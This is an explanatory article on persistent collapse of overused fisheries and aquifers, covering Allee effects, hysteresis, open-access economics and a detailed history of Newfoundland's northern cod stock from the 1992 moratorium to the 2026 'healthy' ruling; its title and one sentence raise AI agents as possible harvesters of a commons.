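# Why some overused fisheries and aquifers do not recover after the overuse stops, and whether AI agents could cause such collapses

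## How a collapse can outlast its cause

In a persistent collapse, an overused natural resource fails to recover in the time that simple models predict once the overuse stops. Most of the well-studied examples are fish stocks. The most famous is Newfoundland's northern cod. Canada closed the main fishery in 1992 and did not class the stock as healthy until 2026. Aquifers, the underground layers of rock and sediment that hold water, can also stay depleted long after the pumping slows. A stock's growth depends on how much is taken from it, whoever does the harvesting, so the same problem could arise with AI agents, which are programs that make repeated decisions and act on them.

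Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022) argue in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* that depleted populations often fail to recover after the threat that caused their decline is removed, although conservation planning commonly assumes they will. Simple models predict that most overfished stocks should return to a fully productive size in less than a decade if fishing falls far enough. In *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations*, Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues (2013) compared this prediction with the records of 153 fish and invertebrate stocks. Stocks with an average history of fishing could generally recover that quickly if fishing fell quickly and the stock had not collapsed, which the paper defines as dropping below a fifth of its productive size. Collapsed stocks could take decades to recover, and how many decades was hard to predict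 with much confidence.

### Commons and open access

Most fisheries and aquifers are commons, also called common-pool resources. A commons is a resource where whatever one user takes is gone for the others, and where keeping people out is very expensive (Li, Liu and Tu, *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, 2026). A commons is under open access when anyone may harvest it without limit.

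A made-up example shows how open access depletes a fish stock. Suppose a day at sea catches one millionth of the stock, a tonne of fish sells for $1,000, and the day costs $200 in fuel and wages. With 500,000 tonnes in the water, a boat catches half a tonne a day and makes a profit of $300. That profit attracts more boats until the stock falls to 200,000 tonnes, where a day's catch sells for $200 and only covers its cost. If better engines halve the cost of a day, the stock falls to 100,000 tonnes. In the standard model the stock settles at c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of fishing effort, p is the price of fish and q is the share of the stock that a unit of effort catches. An owner who holds back for a day loses the whole day's profit, and other boats catch most of the fish left behind.

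This explains how a fish stock gets depleted, but not why it would stay depleted after fishing stops. That depends on how fish populations grow.

### Growth, deaths and the largest steady catch

A fish stock gains weight as young fish join it and surviving fish grow, and loses weight as fish die. Fishing mortality (F) is the yearly rate at which fish die from fishing, and natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from everything else, including predators, disease and hunger. Both are usually continuous rates, meaning they apply throughout the year to the fish still alive. An F of 0.2 acting alone would leave about 82% of the fish alive after a year. A common measure of a stock's size is spawning stock biomass (SSB), the total weight of the fish old enough to breed.

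A fish stock's surplus production is the amount it would grow in a year without fishing. The stock grows if the year's catch is less than this amount and shrinks if the catch is more.

In the simplest model of the surplus, the logistic equation, growth per head is r(1 − B/K), where B is the present size of the stock, K is the largest size its surroundings can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is very small. As B falls, growth per head rises. This effect is called compensation, and it is the reason to expect any recovery. Hilborn, Hively and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding*, list the usual causes: when fish are few, each one has more food and a better chance of finding a hiding place, and disease spreads less easily.

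Compensation seems to be the normal pattern. Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, reconstructed yearly growth rates for 77 stocks, leaving out the effect of fishing. In 75 of them, the fitted growth rate was lowest when the stock was largest. The two exceptions were cod stocks in the Northwest Atlantic.

Total surplus is growth per head multiplied by the size of the stock, so it is small when the stock is either tiny or near its carrying capacity, K. In the logistic model, it peaks when the stock is at K/2. The surplus at that size is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch the stock can support year after year. BMSY is the stock size that produces MSY, called the "fully productive size" in earlier paragraphs. FMSY is the fishing mortality that takes MSY from a stock of that size, and it equals r/2 in this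 model.

Managers use BMSY as a target or a benchmark, and they set a second, much lower threshold as a warning. In Canada this threshold is called the limit reference point (LRP), and a stock below it is in the "critical zone". *Forecasting the Major Influences of Predation and Environment on Cod Recovery*, a modelling study of one Canadian stock, treats the LRP as the level below which serious or irreversible harm has already happened. The logistic equation gives no reason to expect irreversible harm, because in it even a very small stock recovers if people leave it alone.

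### When small numbers slow growth

In an Allee effect, which fisheries scientists often call depensation, growth per head falls as the population shrinks, which is the reverse of compensation. The Allee threshold is the population size below which this fall begins. In the strong form, growth per head eventually turns negative, and "threshold" then usually means the lower size below which the population shrinks even without harvest.

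The textbook mechanism is that mates become hard to find when a population is small. Hilborn and colleagues model mating as chance encounters, so that a female's probability of meeting at least one male is 1 − e^(−pN), where N is the number of males and p is her chance of meeting any given one. If half the females find a mate when there are 1,000 males, practically all of them do when there are 10,000, but only about 7% do when there are 100. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* describes a similar problem in animals such as abalone and sea urchins, which barely move and whose eggs often go unfertilised when neighbours are far apart.

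Predators can produce the same pattern. If seals eat roughly the same number of cod each year regardless of how many there are, the share they eat rises as the cod decline. Ecologists call this a predator pit. Kuparinen and Hutchings tested the idea on a simulated cod population in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* (2014). They fished the population to below 5% of its carrying capacity, the size its surroundings could support, then stopped all fishing and raised natural mortality by various amounts whenever the population was under 20% of capacity. A 50% increase in mortality made little difference to the pace of recovery, but a 75% increase delayed it severely. When mortality was doubled, the population had reached only 10–15% of capacity after a hundred years without fishing. The effect is this uneven because extra deaths do little visible harm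 until they use up the margin that compensation provides.

### A stock with a threshold

A worked example shows how the pieces fit together. Take a stock with a maximum size of 1,000,000 tonnes, and let b be its present size as a share of that maximum. Suppose that growth per head, after natural deaths but before fishing, is

(1 − b)(b − 0.1) a year.

The first bracketed term represents crowding, as in the logistic model. The second represents a strong Allee effect, which makes growth negative when the stock is below 100,000 tonnes. Li and colleagues give an equation of the same form. The table compares this stock with an ordinary logistic stock that has the same maximum size and r = 0.2.

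| Stock size (tonnes) | Yearly growth per head, with threshold | Yearly growth per head, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 550,000 | 20.25% | 9% |
| 300,000 | 14% | 14% |
| 150,000 | 4.25% | 17% |
| 110,000 | 0.9% | 17.8% |
| 80,000 | −1.8% | 18.4% |

Fishing subtracts F from these figures. The highest value in the threshold column is 20.25%, at 550,000 tonnes. If F stays above 0.2025, growth cannot keep up at any stock size, and the stock must collapse.

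A small increase in F can cause a collapse. At F = 0.20, the stock can stay at 600,000 tonnes and yield 120,000 tonnes of fish a year, which looks like good management. If F rises to 0.21, the stock declines, slowly at first. It takes about 35 years to fall to 400,000 tonnes, about 12 more to reach 150,000, and another three to reach 80,000.

Those last three years determine whether the stock recovers. If fishing stops at 150,000 tonnes, the stock grows 4.25% a year at first, then faster, and passes 500,000 tonnes in about 12 years. If fishing stops at 80,000 tonnes, the stock still shrinks, by 1.8% a year at first and then faster as numbers fall, and only about 61,000 tonnes are left after ten years.

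The logistic stock has no such trap. It grows from 80,000 tonnes back to its BMSY of 500,000 tonnes in (1/r) × ln(11.5) years, where 11.5 is the factor by which the ratio of filled to unfilled capacity must grow. That takes about 12 years if r = 0.2, and just under six if r = 0.43, the average among the stocks that Neubauer and colleagues studied. Predictions of recovery within a decade come from calculations like this.

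Managers rarely stop all fishing. If they instead halve F, from 0.20 to 0.10, a large stock settles at about 870,000 tonnes, but one that has already fallen below 230,000 tonnes keeps shrinking. This dependence on the stock's history is called hysteresis. The stock does not recover along the path by which it declined, so undoing the damage takes more than removing its cause. At 150,000 tonnes, the stock grows only if F falls below 0.0425, although it once withstood an F of 0.20.

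In *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*, the economist Ted To (2026) builds in hysteresis more directly, with two thresholds. Reproduction drops when the stock falls below one level, and returns to normal only after the stock climbs past a second, higher level. Recovery is always possible in that model, but if the stock has fallen far enough, the catches forgone to allow recovery are worth more than the recovery itself. A planner who cares about the total value of the harvest therefore leaves the stock where it is.

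Whether a population recovers can depend on how quickly conditions change, as well as on how far the population falls. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) begins with a predator-prey model in which the prey collapses when conditions change too quickly, but later recovers. When the model includes a strong Allee effect, which makes a population shrink once it falls below a certain size, the same collapse ends in extinction.

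A threshold at 10% of maximum size is probably unrealistic for most fish. Hilborn and colleagues looked for depensation in more than 100 stocks that had fallen below a fifth of their largest recorded size. Fewer showed a statistically significant effect than chance alone would produce. For the main groups of fish, the data gave almost no support to an effect that reaches half strength above 4% of the largest recorded size. Few stocks in the data had fallen as low as 1%, though, and Hilborn and colleagues could not rule out depensation at such sizes. Perälä and colleagues disagree with them about at least one stock, the cod off southern Newfoundland. The example therefore shows what a threshold would do if a stock had one, but it is much harder to establish whether any particular stock does.

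### Four situations that look alike

Hutchings and Reynolds (2004), in *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, drew on data from more than 230 populations and reported that most showed little or no change in abundance for up to 15 years after a collapse. At least four different things could keep a stock small for that long, and the stock would look much the same in a survey under any of them.

The harm may not really have stopped. Boats hunting other species still catch the protected one, some catches go unreported, and a cut in F that sounds drastic may be too small for a stock in such poor shape. In the worked example, a stock of 200,000 tonnes loses 2% a year under an F of 0.10, but would grow by 8% without fishing. Fishing often remains too heavy in practice. In Neubauer and colleagues' data, only 23% of the 62 stocks that were still depleted had fishing mortality below FMSY. Hilborn and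 colleagues recount that in 2004 the fisheries scientist Pamela Mace criticized an earlier paper by Hutchings on failed recoveries. She objected that Hutchings had not checked whether fishing had fallen far enough to expect a recovery, and that the paper's records ended too soon to show one.

Recovery may also be under way but slow. Species that mature late and breed little have a low r, and recovery depends heavily on luck, because many stocks rely on an occasional very good year for young fish. Neubauer and colleagues estimated that a moderately depleted stock fished at FMSY typically needs 8 years to recover, but the middle half of their predictions ranged from 5 to 27 years. A threshold can also slow a stock that is safely above it. In the example, a stock that is at 110,000 tonnes when fishing stops reaches only about 128,000 tonnes after ten years, a gain that a survey could easily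 miss. It reaches 500,000 tonnes about 16 years later. The right policy is to wait, but that is hard to defend when the stock has grown so little in ten years.

A third possibility is that the population's own small size holds it down, as with the stock at 80,000 tonnes. Waiting does not help such a stock, which may shrink further. But if hatcheries or a run of good years raised it well above its threshold, it would keep growing unaided, because its surroundings could still support a million tonnes.

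Finally, the resource's capacity may itself have shrunk. If the water has warmed or the prey has gone, a sea that once supported 1,000,000 tonnes of fish might now support only 300,000. A stock of 280,000 tonnes would then be near its limit, even though it is 72% below the old capacity, and adding fish would not help because the sea could not support them. Such lasting shifts seem to be common. In research that Hilborn and colleagues summarise, environmental changes best explained the variation in numbers of young fish in half of the stocks, while the size of the parent stock best explained it in only 15%. Aquifers can also lose capacity, through inelastic compaction. When water levels fall, clay layers can compress permanently, which destroys some of the space that held the water.

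The main explanations for persistent collapse differ over which of these situations holds, and the same evidence can often fit more than one. A rise in natural mortality, for example, is hard to interpret. If seals take a larger share of the cod because there are so few cod, the stock is in a predator pit, and a large enough one-time boost to its numbers would let it recover. If they take more because there are now many more seals, conditions are worse for cod however many there are, and the boost would fail. A survey that records only deaths would give the same estimate of natural mortality (M) in both cases.

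## Newfoundland's northern cod from 1992 to 2026

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, in the area managers call 2J3KL. The stock once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world, and its records are unusually good. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) combines trawl surveys, catch records and tagging data in a model that goes back to 1954. The table shows the spawning stock in selected years, summed from the model's estimates for each age of fish, alongside the reported catch.

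| Year | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,508,000 | 507,000 |
| 1968 | 947,000 | 810,000 |
| 1978 | 189,000 | 139,000 |
| 1989 | 864,000 | 254,000 |
| 1992 | 352,000 | 41,000 |
| 1995 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 2005 | 26,000 | 1,300 |
| 2010 | 91,000 | 3,000 |
| 2017 | 451,000 | 12,900 |

### Two declines

Foreign trawlers did most of the early damage. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about 40% of the estimated weight of all the cod in the stock, including young fish. Canadian boats took only 15% of that catch. The first quota, for 1973, was 666,000 tonnes, but the fleets caught only 355,000 tonnes that year, so the quota did not limit the catch. By 1978 the spawning stock had fallen to one-eighth of its 1962 peak.

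In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles and took control of most of the grounds. Canadian boats replaced the foreign ones and were taking 84% of the catch by 1980. Total catches fell, and by 1989 the spawning stock had more than quadrupled, though it was still well below its 1962 size.

Federal scientists and managers thought the stock was doing even better than this. They took good catches as a sign of more fish, but catches were good partly because trawlers had become better at finding cod. The research survey was also hard to interpret because its index of cod biomass jumped from 1.04 million tonnes in 1985 to 2.63 million in 1986, then dropped back to 1.07 million in 1987. A cod stock cannot grow and shrink that fast, so the survey had probably hit some unusually dense groups of fish. As late as 1990, the survey's index of cod numbers was only about a fifth lower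 than in 1983.

By the late 1980s, scientists had concluded that the fleet should catch roughly half as much. Ministers cut the quota more slowly, from 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to 235,000 in 1989 and 190,000 in 1991. Boats reported catching 172,000 tonnes that year, equal to 29% of the spawning stock as Regular and colleagues now estimate it.

### The closure and the low of 1995

Canada imposed a two-year moratorium on the fishery in 1992, then extended it indefinitely in 1993. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that about 30,000 people lost their jobs almost immediately, in the largest layoff in Canadian history. Some counts are higher. The fish plant in Port Union, which had employed about 1,000 people, later reopened as a shrimp plant with 200 workers.

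The stock kept shrinking after the closure. The spawning stock fell from 352,000 tonnes at the start of 1992 to about 79,000 tonnes in 1993, 22,000 in 1994 and 10,000 in 1995, less than 1% of its 1962 peak. The reported catches of 11,000 tonnes in 1993 and 1,300 in 1994 are far too small to explain this decline. Regular and colleagues estimate that natural mortality reached 2.5 around 1992–94, which would leave 8% of the fish alive after a year. Other researchers think that unreported fishing killed many of these cod, which is consistent with the model.

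Many of the survivors gathered in Smith Sound, an inlet on Newfoundland's east coast. Acoustic surveys found between 10,000 and 26,000 tonnes of cod there from 1995 to 2007. The whole region held at most about 35,000 tonnes of spawning fish between 1995 and 2005, according to the model's estimates.

### Fishing under the moratorium

Small inshore fisheries for cod continued in most years of the moratorium. From 1998 to 2002 the government allowed a limited commercial fishery near the coast, with quotas of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes. These quotas were tiny by the standards of the 1980s, but so was the stock. In 1999 boats caught 8,500 tonnes from a spawning stock of about 35,000 tonnes, and fishing mortality reached 0.20. It was between 0.13 and 0.16 for the next three years. Natural mortality was higher, at 0.7 to 0.9 from 2000 to 2003. By 2003 the spawning stock had shrunk to about 23,000 tonnes.

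The government closed the inshore fishery in 2003. That year's official catch was 994 tonnes, of which 780 tonnes were cod from a mass die-off in Smith Sound. Fishing mortality has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, which means fishing has killed less than 5% of the older cod each year.

In 2006 the government reopened recreational fishing and opened a "stewardship" fishery, which gave each inshore licence holder an annual allowance. The reported catch grew from 2,700 tonnes in 2006 to 13,000 in 2023, the last full year of the moratorium. These figures leave out most of the recreational catch, which nobody measures directly. Based on tagged fish, it was estimated at about 1,900 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2019.

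### Slow growth, then a stall

The logistic equation gives a rough idea of how late the recovery was. The 2026 assessment implies a BMSY of about 594,000 tonnes. At r = 0.43, the average among the stocks that Neubauer and colleagues studied, the stock would grow from 10,000 tonnes to BMSY in 11 years without fishing, by 2006. At r = 0.2, it would take 24 years, until 2019. The real spawning stock was still only 26,000 tonnes in 2005.

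The stock then grew 17-fold in 12 years, or about 27% a year. A logistic stock with r = 0.2 never grows faster than 22% a year, so a slow breeding rate alone cannot explain the lack of recovery in the decade after 1995, and some other factor must have held the stock back and later weakened.

The growth stopped around 2017. From then until 2024, surplus production was close to zero, although fishing was very light. Federal scientists link the stall mainly to a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat.

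### A lower limit

In 2021 federal scientists estimated the spawning stock at 411,000 tonnes. This was still only 52% of the limit reference point (LRP), the level below which a stock is officially in serious trouble, and implies an LRP of about 790,000 tonnes. They had set the LRP at the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period in which the cod had produced even moderate numbers of young.

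Scientists then went two years without assessing the stock. Mechanical trouble with old research ships cut short the 2021 survey, and in 2022 the crews spent their time comparing the old ships' catches with those of the replacement ships. Scientists used the gap to rebuild the assessment model and reviewed the new version in October 2023.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes a new model that begins in 1954, whereas the earlier one began in 1983. The longer record, together with surveys of very young cod, lets scientists estimate how many young a spawning stock of a given size produces. They could then estimate BMSY, the stock size that supports the maximum sustainable yield, and they set the new limit at 40% of it, in line with federal guidelines.

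The new model put the 2021 spawning stock at 368,000 tonnes, slightly less than before. This was 1.16 times the new limit, which implies a limit of about 317,000 tonnes. The stock was therefore reclassified as having been out of the critical zone since 2016. The department acknowledged that the lower limit had caused the change, since the estimated amount of cod had not risen. Oceans North, a conservation group, supported updating the model in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), and noted that estimates of the stock's size were similar to the old ones.

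The old limit was worth replacing because it rested on a single decade, while the new one draws on about 70 years of data. But the new limit is tied to an estimate of BMSY that depends heavily on natural mortality. When more cod die of natural causes, the estimate falls, and so does the limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) warns that if natural mortality rises, the same amount of cod will appear to be in better shape. It also describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, although the figures above make it about two and a half times as high.

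### Reopening the fishery

The 2024 assessment put the spawning stock at 342,000 tonnes, 1.2 times the limit that marks the top of the critical zone, with a 22% chance that the stock was below that limit. It projected a 42% chance that the stock would be in the critical zone in 2027 even with no fishing, and a 52% chance if the total catch doubled to 27,000 tonnes. The chance that the stock would grow was below 50% at every level of catch.

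The new status still had a practical effect, because the law no longer required a rebuilding plan (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2024). Oceana Canada (2024), a conservation charity, warned that the stock's growth had stagnated and that catches at current or higher levels could bring an earlier and deeper decline.

The government ended the moratorium in 2024, 32 years after it began. The first quota was 18,947 tonnes, about 46% more than the 12,999 tonnes it had allowed the stewardship fishery. The government doubled the quota to about 38,000 tonnes for the season that began in July 2025. The reported catch for the 2025 calendar year was 28,000 tonnes, more than twice the 2023 catch.

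Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) gave only weak support for that increase. It estimated the spawning stock at 524,000 tonnes but found no growth since 2017. The chance of a decline by 2028 was 59% without fishing and 71% with a catch of about 43,000 tonnes a year.

### The "healthy" ruling of 2026

A year later the outlook had reversed. Scientists met in March 2026 and estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (95% confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000), or 2.3 times the limit (interval 1.4 to 3.7). Fisheries and Oceans Canada published their findings in July as *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

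For the first time, the stock also had an upper threshold, above which Canada classes it as healthy. The threshold is 80% of BMSY, or twice the limit. The report's ratios imply a limit of about 238,000 tonnes and an upper threshold of about 475,000 tonnes. The scientists estimated a 70% chance that the stock was above the upper threshold.

The cod were also dying at a lower rate. The scientists estimated natural mortality at 0.26 in 2025, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.49, compared with an average of 0.47 since 1995. Without fishing, the 2025 rate would kill 23% of the older cod in a year, and the average rate would kill 37%. Fishing mortality was 0.04. Warmer water and more capelin had improved conditions, and the stock was producing about 80% as many young fish as before the collapse.

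On June 12, 2026, the government raised the quota by 55%, from 38,000 tonnes to just under 60,000. According to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026), inshore boats received 70% of the new quota. The share for larger boats that fish farther out grew the most in relative terms, from 4,000 tonnes to 12,000.

The scientists had projected what different catches would do to the stock by 2029:

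| Total catch per year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller spawning stock than in 2026 | Chance of critical zone | Chance of healthy zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 21,434 | 28% | 2% | 74% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% | 53% |

The 64,301-tonne row is probably the closest to the new policy. The table's totals include recreational and other fishing, which added almost 5,000 tonnes to the commercial quota in the 2025–26 season. If that amount stays the same, the new total is about 64,000 tonnes. The risk of decline is eight percentage points higher in this row than at a catch of 42,867 tonnes, while the risk of returning to the critical zone stays small.

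All these odds assume that capelin stay at their average level for 2024–26, and capelin are hard to predict. Even with an annual catch of 42,867 tonnes, the 95% interval for the spawning stock in 2029 runs from just below the limit to more than six times the limit.

Dwan Street, president of the fishers' union, told VOCM that the new quota keeps the harvest rate at 12% and is "very sustainable". Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that fishers were taking only 5–7% of the stock a year, compared with a widely accepted standard of about 20%. Street's figure seems to refer to the 2026 quota, which is about 11% of the spawning stock, and Eddy's to the 2025 catch, which was about 6%. Eddy does not expect the new quota to harm the stock.

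### How much of the improvement is cod

The charity Oceana Canada immediately disputed the "healthy" label. Its *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) argued that the amount of cod had not meaningfully increased, and attributed the new status largely to a lower limit and upward revisions of the estimated spawning stock.

Oceana is right about the classification for the period since 2021. The spawning stock went from 0.52 times the limit in the 2021 assessment to 2.28 times the limit in 2026, mostly because the limit fell by a factor of 3.3. The estimated amount of cod rose by a factor of only 1.3, from 411,000 to 542,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges in its 2026 assessment that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the change in biomass justifies.

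Since the reopening, by contrast, most of the improvement in the stock's status has come from a higher estimate of cod. Between the 2024 and 2026 assessments, the estimated spawning stock rose by 58%, while the limit fell by only 14%. The lower limit still changed the stock's classification. If the limit had stayed at its 2024 value of 276,000 tonnes, the healthy zone would have begun at 552,000 tonnes, slightly above the 2026 stock estimate.

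Whether the cod really increased is harder to settle, because each new assessment also revised the estimates for earlier years:

| | 2024 assessment (tonnes) | 2025 assessment (tonnes) | 2026 assessment (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning stock in 2022 | 462,000 | 541,000 | 284,000 |
| Spawning stock in 2023 | 425,000 | 496,000 | 291,000 |
| Spawning stock in 2024 | 342,000 | 444,000 | 338,000 |
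| Spawning stock in 2025 | – | 524,000 | 449,000 |
| Spawning stock in 2026 | – | – | 542,000 |
| Limit (LRP) | 276,000 | 260,000 | 238,000 |

The last column, which applies one method to every year, shows a rise of 60% in two years, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. This is a fairer comparison than the headline figures for 2025 and 2026, which barely changed, from 524,000 tonnes to 542,000, because a difference between two assessments mixes changes in the stock with changes in the model. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 barely overlap, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Oceana's complaint about upward revisions fits the 2025 assessment, which raised the estimate for 2024 by 102,000 tonnes, but the 2026 assessment reversed that increase.

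The rise depends on a decision to leave out all tagging data from 2020 onward. Scientists release tagged cod, and fishers who catch them send back the tags, so more returned tags indicate heavier fishing. Catches more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but tag returns did not increase. Taken at face value, this means that fishing was lighter than the catch reports and surveys suggest, and therefore that there were more cod in the sea. The conflict made the model's estimates unstable, so the scientists excluded the data as an interim measure.

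Excluding these tags probably did not inflate the 2026 estimate, since they pointed to a larger stock. But it probably helped lower the estimates for 2022 and 2023, which makes the later growth look steeper. Nobody yet knows why so few tags came back. Fishers may be reporting fewer of them, or the program may have tagged too few fish in the north, where cod seem to be increasing. The trawl survey may miss cod that spend the winter near shore or have moved north of the survey area, and its 2025 coverage was incomplete.

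The revisions also suggest that the official intervals are too narrow. In 2025 the department gave an interval of 433,000 to 677,000 tonnes for the 2022 spawning stock. A year later it gave 198,000 to 410,000 tonnes for the same date, and the two intervals do not overlap. The 2026 estimate could be wrong by a similar amount.

### Compared with the past

The spawning stock, at 542,000 tonnes, is about 36% of its 1962 peak and 63% of its 1989 level. It is slightly below the 1980s average, which Regular and colleagues estimate at about 587,000 tonnes, so northern cod would still be in the critical zone under the pre-2023 definition of the limit. The fish are smaller for their age than they were in 2015, so each tonne of catch now removes more of them. The 2026 quota is less than a quarter of the 1988 quota.

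Even so, the stock has clearly rebounded from its collapse. The lowest recent estimate, 284,000 tonnes for 2022, is 28 times the figure for 1995, a difference far too large for the disputes over limits or tags to explain. But the stock did not pass even the lowered limit until 2016, 24 years after the closure. It is now at 91% of BMSY, by the department's central estimate.

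## The view that fishing was not cut enough or soon enough

The simplest explanation for a persistent collapse is that people kept fishing too hard or cut back too late. On this view, most depleted stocks rebuild once fishing falls substantially, and those that seem not to recover are usually still being fished or were until recently. Northern cod partly fits this view, since inshore boats kept catching it through most of the moratorium. But it is hard to decide how far fishing must fall, and for how long, before a stock that stays small counts as evidence against the view.

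### Ninety populations after a collapse

Hutchings (2000), in *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, found very little evidence that fish populations recover quickly from long declines, except perhaps herring and their relatives. Hutchings and Reynolds later set out the results in detail. For each of 90 populations, Hutchings found the 15-year period in which the breeding stock fell by the largest proportion, and called that fall a collapse. Fifteen years after the collapse, only 12% of the populations had returned to their size before it, all of them in the herring family. Another 40%, mostly cod and their relatives, had hardly recovered.

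Fishing records existed for 56 of the populations. In 36 of them, boats took a smaller share of the fish after the collapse. Those 36 returned to an average of 39% of their earlier size, compared with 29% for populations where fishing had stayed the same or increased. But the size of the cut made no detectable difference to recovery 5, 10 or 15 years later. Hutchings and Reynolds concluded that less fishing is necessary for recovery but not always sufficient.

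They also reported that the populations that had fallen furthest recovered least, even where fishing had eased. This is partly because larger declines take longer to reverse at the same growth rate. At 20% growth a year, a population that has halved needs about four years to regain its old size, and one that has lost 90% needs about 13.

### How large a cut is large enough

In 2004, Pamela Mace objected mainly that Hutchings had not checked whether fishing fell far enough, and that the records ended too soon. She also noted that Hutchings looked for the steepest decline in each record regardless of where it began, so some "collapses" might have started from an unusually large stock. Hutchings and Reynolds addressed the last point, reporting that the starting size was on average only 81% of the largest on record and that none of the stocks was unfished when its record began.

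The objection about the size of the cuts is harder to answer, because comparing fishing before and after a collapse does not show whether the new level is low enough. Take a logistic stock with r = 0.4, so that FMSY is 0.2. If managers halve F from 0.9 to 0.45, fishing still removes fish faster than the stock can grow at any size, so the stock keeps shrinking. If they halve it from 0.3 to 0.15, the stock grows to 62.5% of its carrying capacity, which is above BMSY. Because both cuts are 50%, a study that mixes such cases could easily find that the size of the cut does not matter, even if fishing alone were preventing recovery.

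A large cut in fishing can still be too small, as happened with North Sea cod. Hutchings and Reynolds report that in 2001 boats were catching two out of every three cod older than one year. By the start of 2005, limits on fishing effort had lowered fishing mortality by an estimated 37%. A cut of that size from the 2001 level would still leave boats catching about half of those cod each year.

Fishing can also be heavy when the quota is small. Hutchings and Reynolds cite a federal estimate that boats took more than 35% of northern cod older than five in 2002, though the later reconstruction by Regular and colleagues implies less than half that share.

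Mace also listed about 30 stocks that grew after large cuts in fishing. One was the scallops of Georges Bank, a shallow area off New England. Managers closed about half of the productive scallop ground, reduced allowed fishing days by 41% and limited crew sizes. Fishing mortality fell from 1.74 in 1991 to 0.09 in 2002, and the weight of scallops rose more than 23-fold. In the North Sea, the spawning stock of herring grew from 48,000 tonnes in 1977 to 2.2 million in 2003, after average fishing mortality dropped by about two-thirds.

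These cases show that some badly depleted stocks rebound strongly, but not how often this happens, because Mace chose stocks that had grown. She acknowledged a smaller number of failures, including northern cod.

### Counting the recoveries that have not finished

A fairer test has to include stocks that failed to recover and those whose outcome is not yet known. Neubauer and colleagues, including Hutchings, attempted this in 2013. Among 153 stocks, they found 184 occasions on which a stock had fallen below half of BMSY, and they modelled how many years each took to return to BMSY.

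Many depleted stocks had not recovered by the time their records ended. Suppose three stocks recover after 4, 6 and 8 years, and three others are still depleted after 15. Averaging only the completed recoveries gives six years, although half of the stocks have already taken more than 15. Neubauer and colleagues avoided this error by using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a trial ends. It treats a stock that is still depleted after 15 years as having a recovery time of more than 15 years, without guessing how much more.

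The results favour the view that fishing is the main obstacle, at least for typical stocks. A moderately depleted stock is predicted to recover in a median of 5 years if fishing stops entirely, compared with 8 years at FMSY. The slowest quarter of predicted recoveries take more than 10 years without fishing and more than 27 years at FMSY. A complete closure therefore saves little time in a typical case, and its main benefit is to make a very long wait much less likely.

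Delay is harmful because it lets depleted stocks collapse, after which they recover more slowly and much less predictably. For some collapsed cod stocks, the median predicted recovery time was about ten years, with a wide range. Atlantic halibut off New England had been at around 1% of BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield, for about a century before rebuilding began, and their expected recovery was even slower. A third of the stocks depleted at the time of the study had already collapsed.

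A long history of overfishing did not always slow recovery. Stocks fished at about twice FMSY for more than 50 years tended to recover faster and more predictably than stocks depleted at the same rate in under 30 years. This may be because fish under steady fishing pressure come to breed at a younger age. Only very heavy fishing over a long period, at about six times FMSY, seemed to reduce a stock's ability to rebuild.

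Recovery also depends heavily on luck. The model predicts that even stocks fished at twice FMSY will recover eventually, although a logistic stock could not grow at all at that rate. Such a recovery would need some other help, such as a run of years in which many young fish survive. A run of poor years could likewise presumably keep a stock small even when fishing is light.

Hilborn and colleagues looked at the problem more directly with data on 358 stocks. They picked out the years in which a stock was below a fifth of BMSY and was fished at less than a fifth of the sustainable rate. The stock grew in 82% of these 84 cases. They concluded that fishing mortality is the key to recovery, but warned that environmental change can have a major effect on how long recovery takes and how far it goes.

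This is strong evidence for the general pattern but weaker evidence about the exceptions, because a stock can grow for a year without recovering, and a few stocks that failed to recover could account for most of the years of decline. The database may also lack some of the worst cases. As Hilborn and colleagues point out, a stock fished to commercial extinction long ago would probably not have a modern assessment.

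### Newer evidence from around the world

More recent work also points to fishing as the usual obstacle to recovery. In the 77 stocks that Keith and colleagues studied, the median growth rate was about 9% a year with the effect of fishing left out, and about −3% with it included.

They then simulated each stock's future without fishing, drawing birth and natural death rates at random from its own past. In 62 of the 77 cases, the stock was very likely to double within 20 years. Doubling is a modest test, since a stock at 5% of BMSY would still be at only 10% afterward. But the result suggests that these 62 stocks could at least begin to rebuild under conditions like those in their records, which end in 2018 at the latest. For the other 15, a fishing ban might not be enough.

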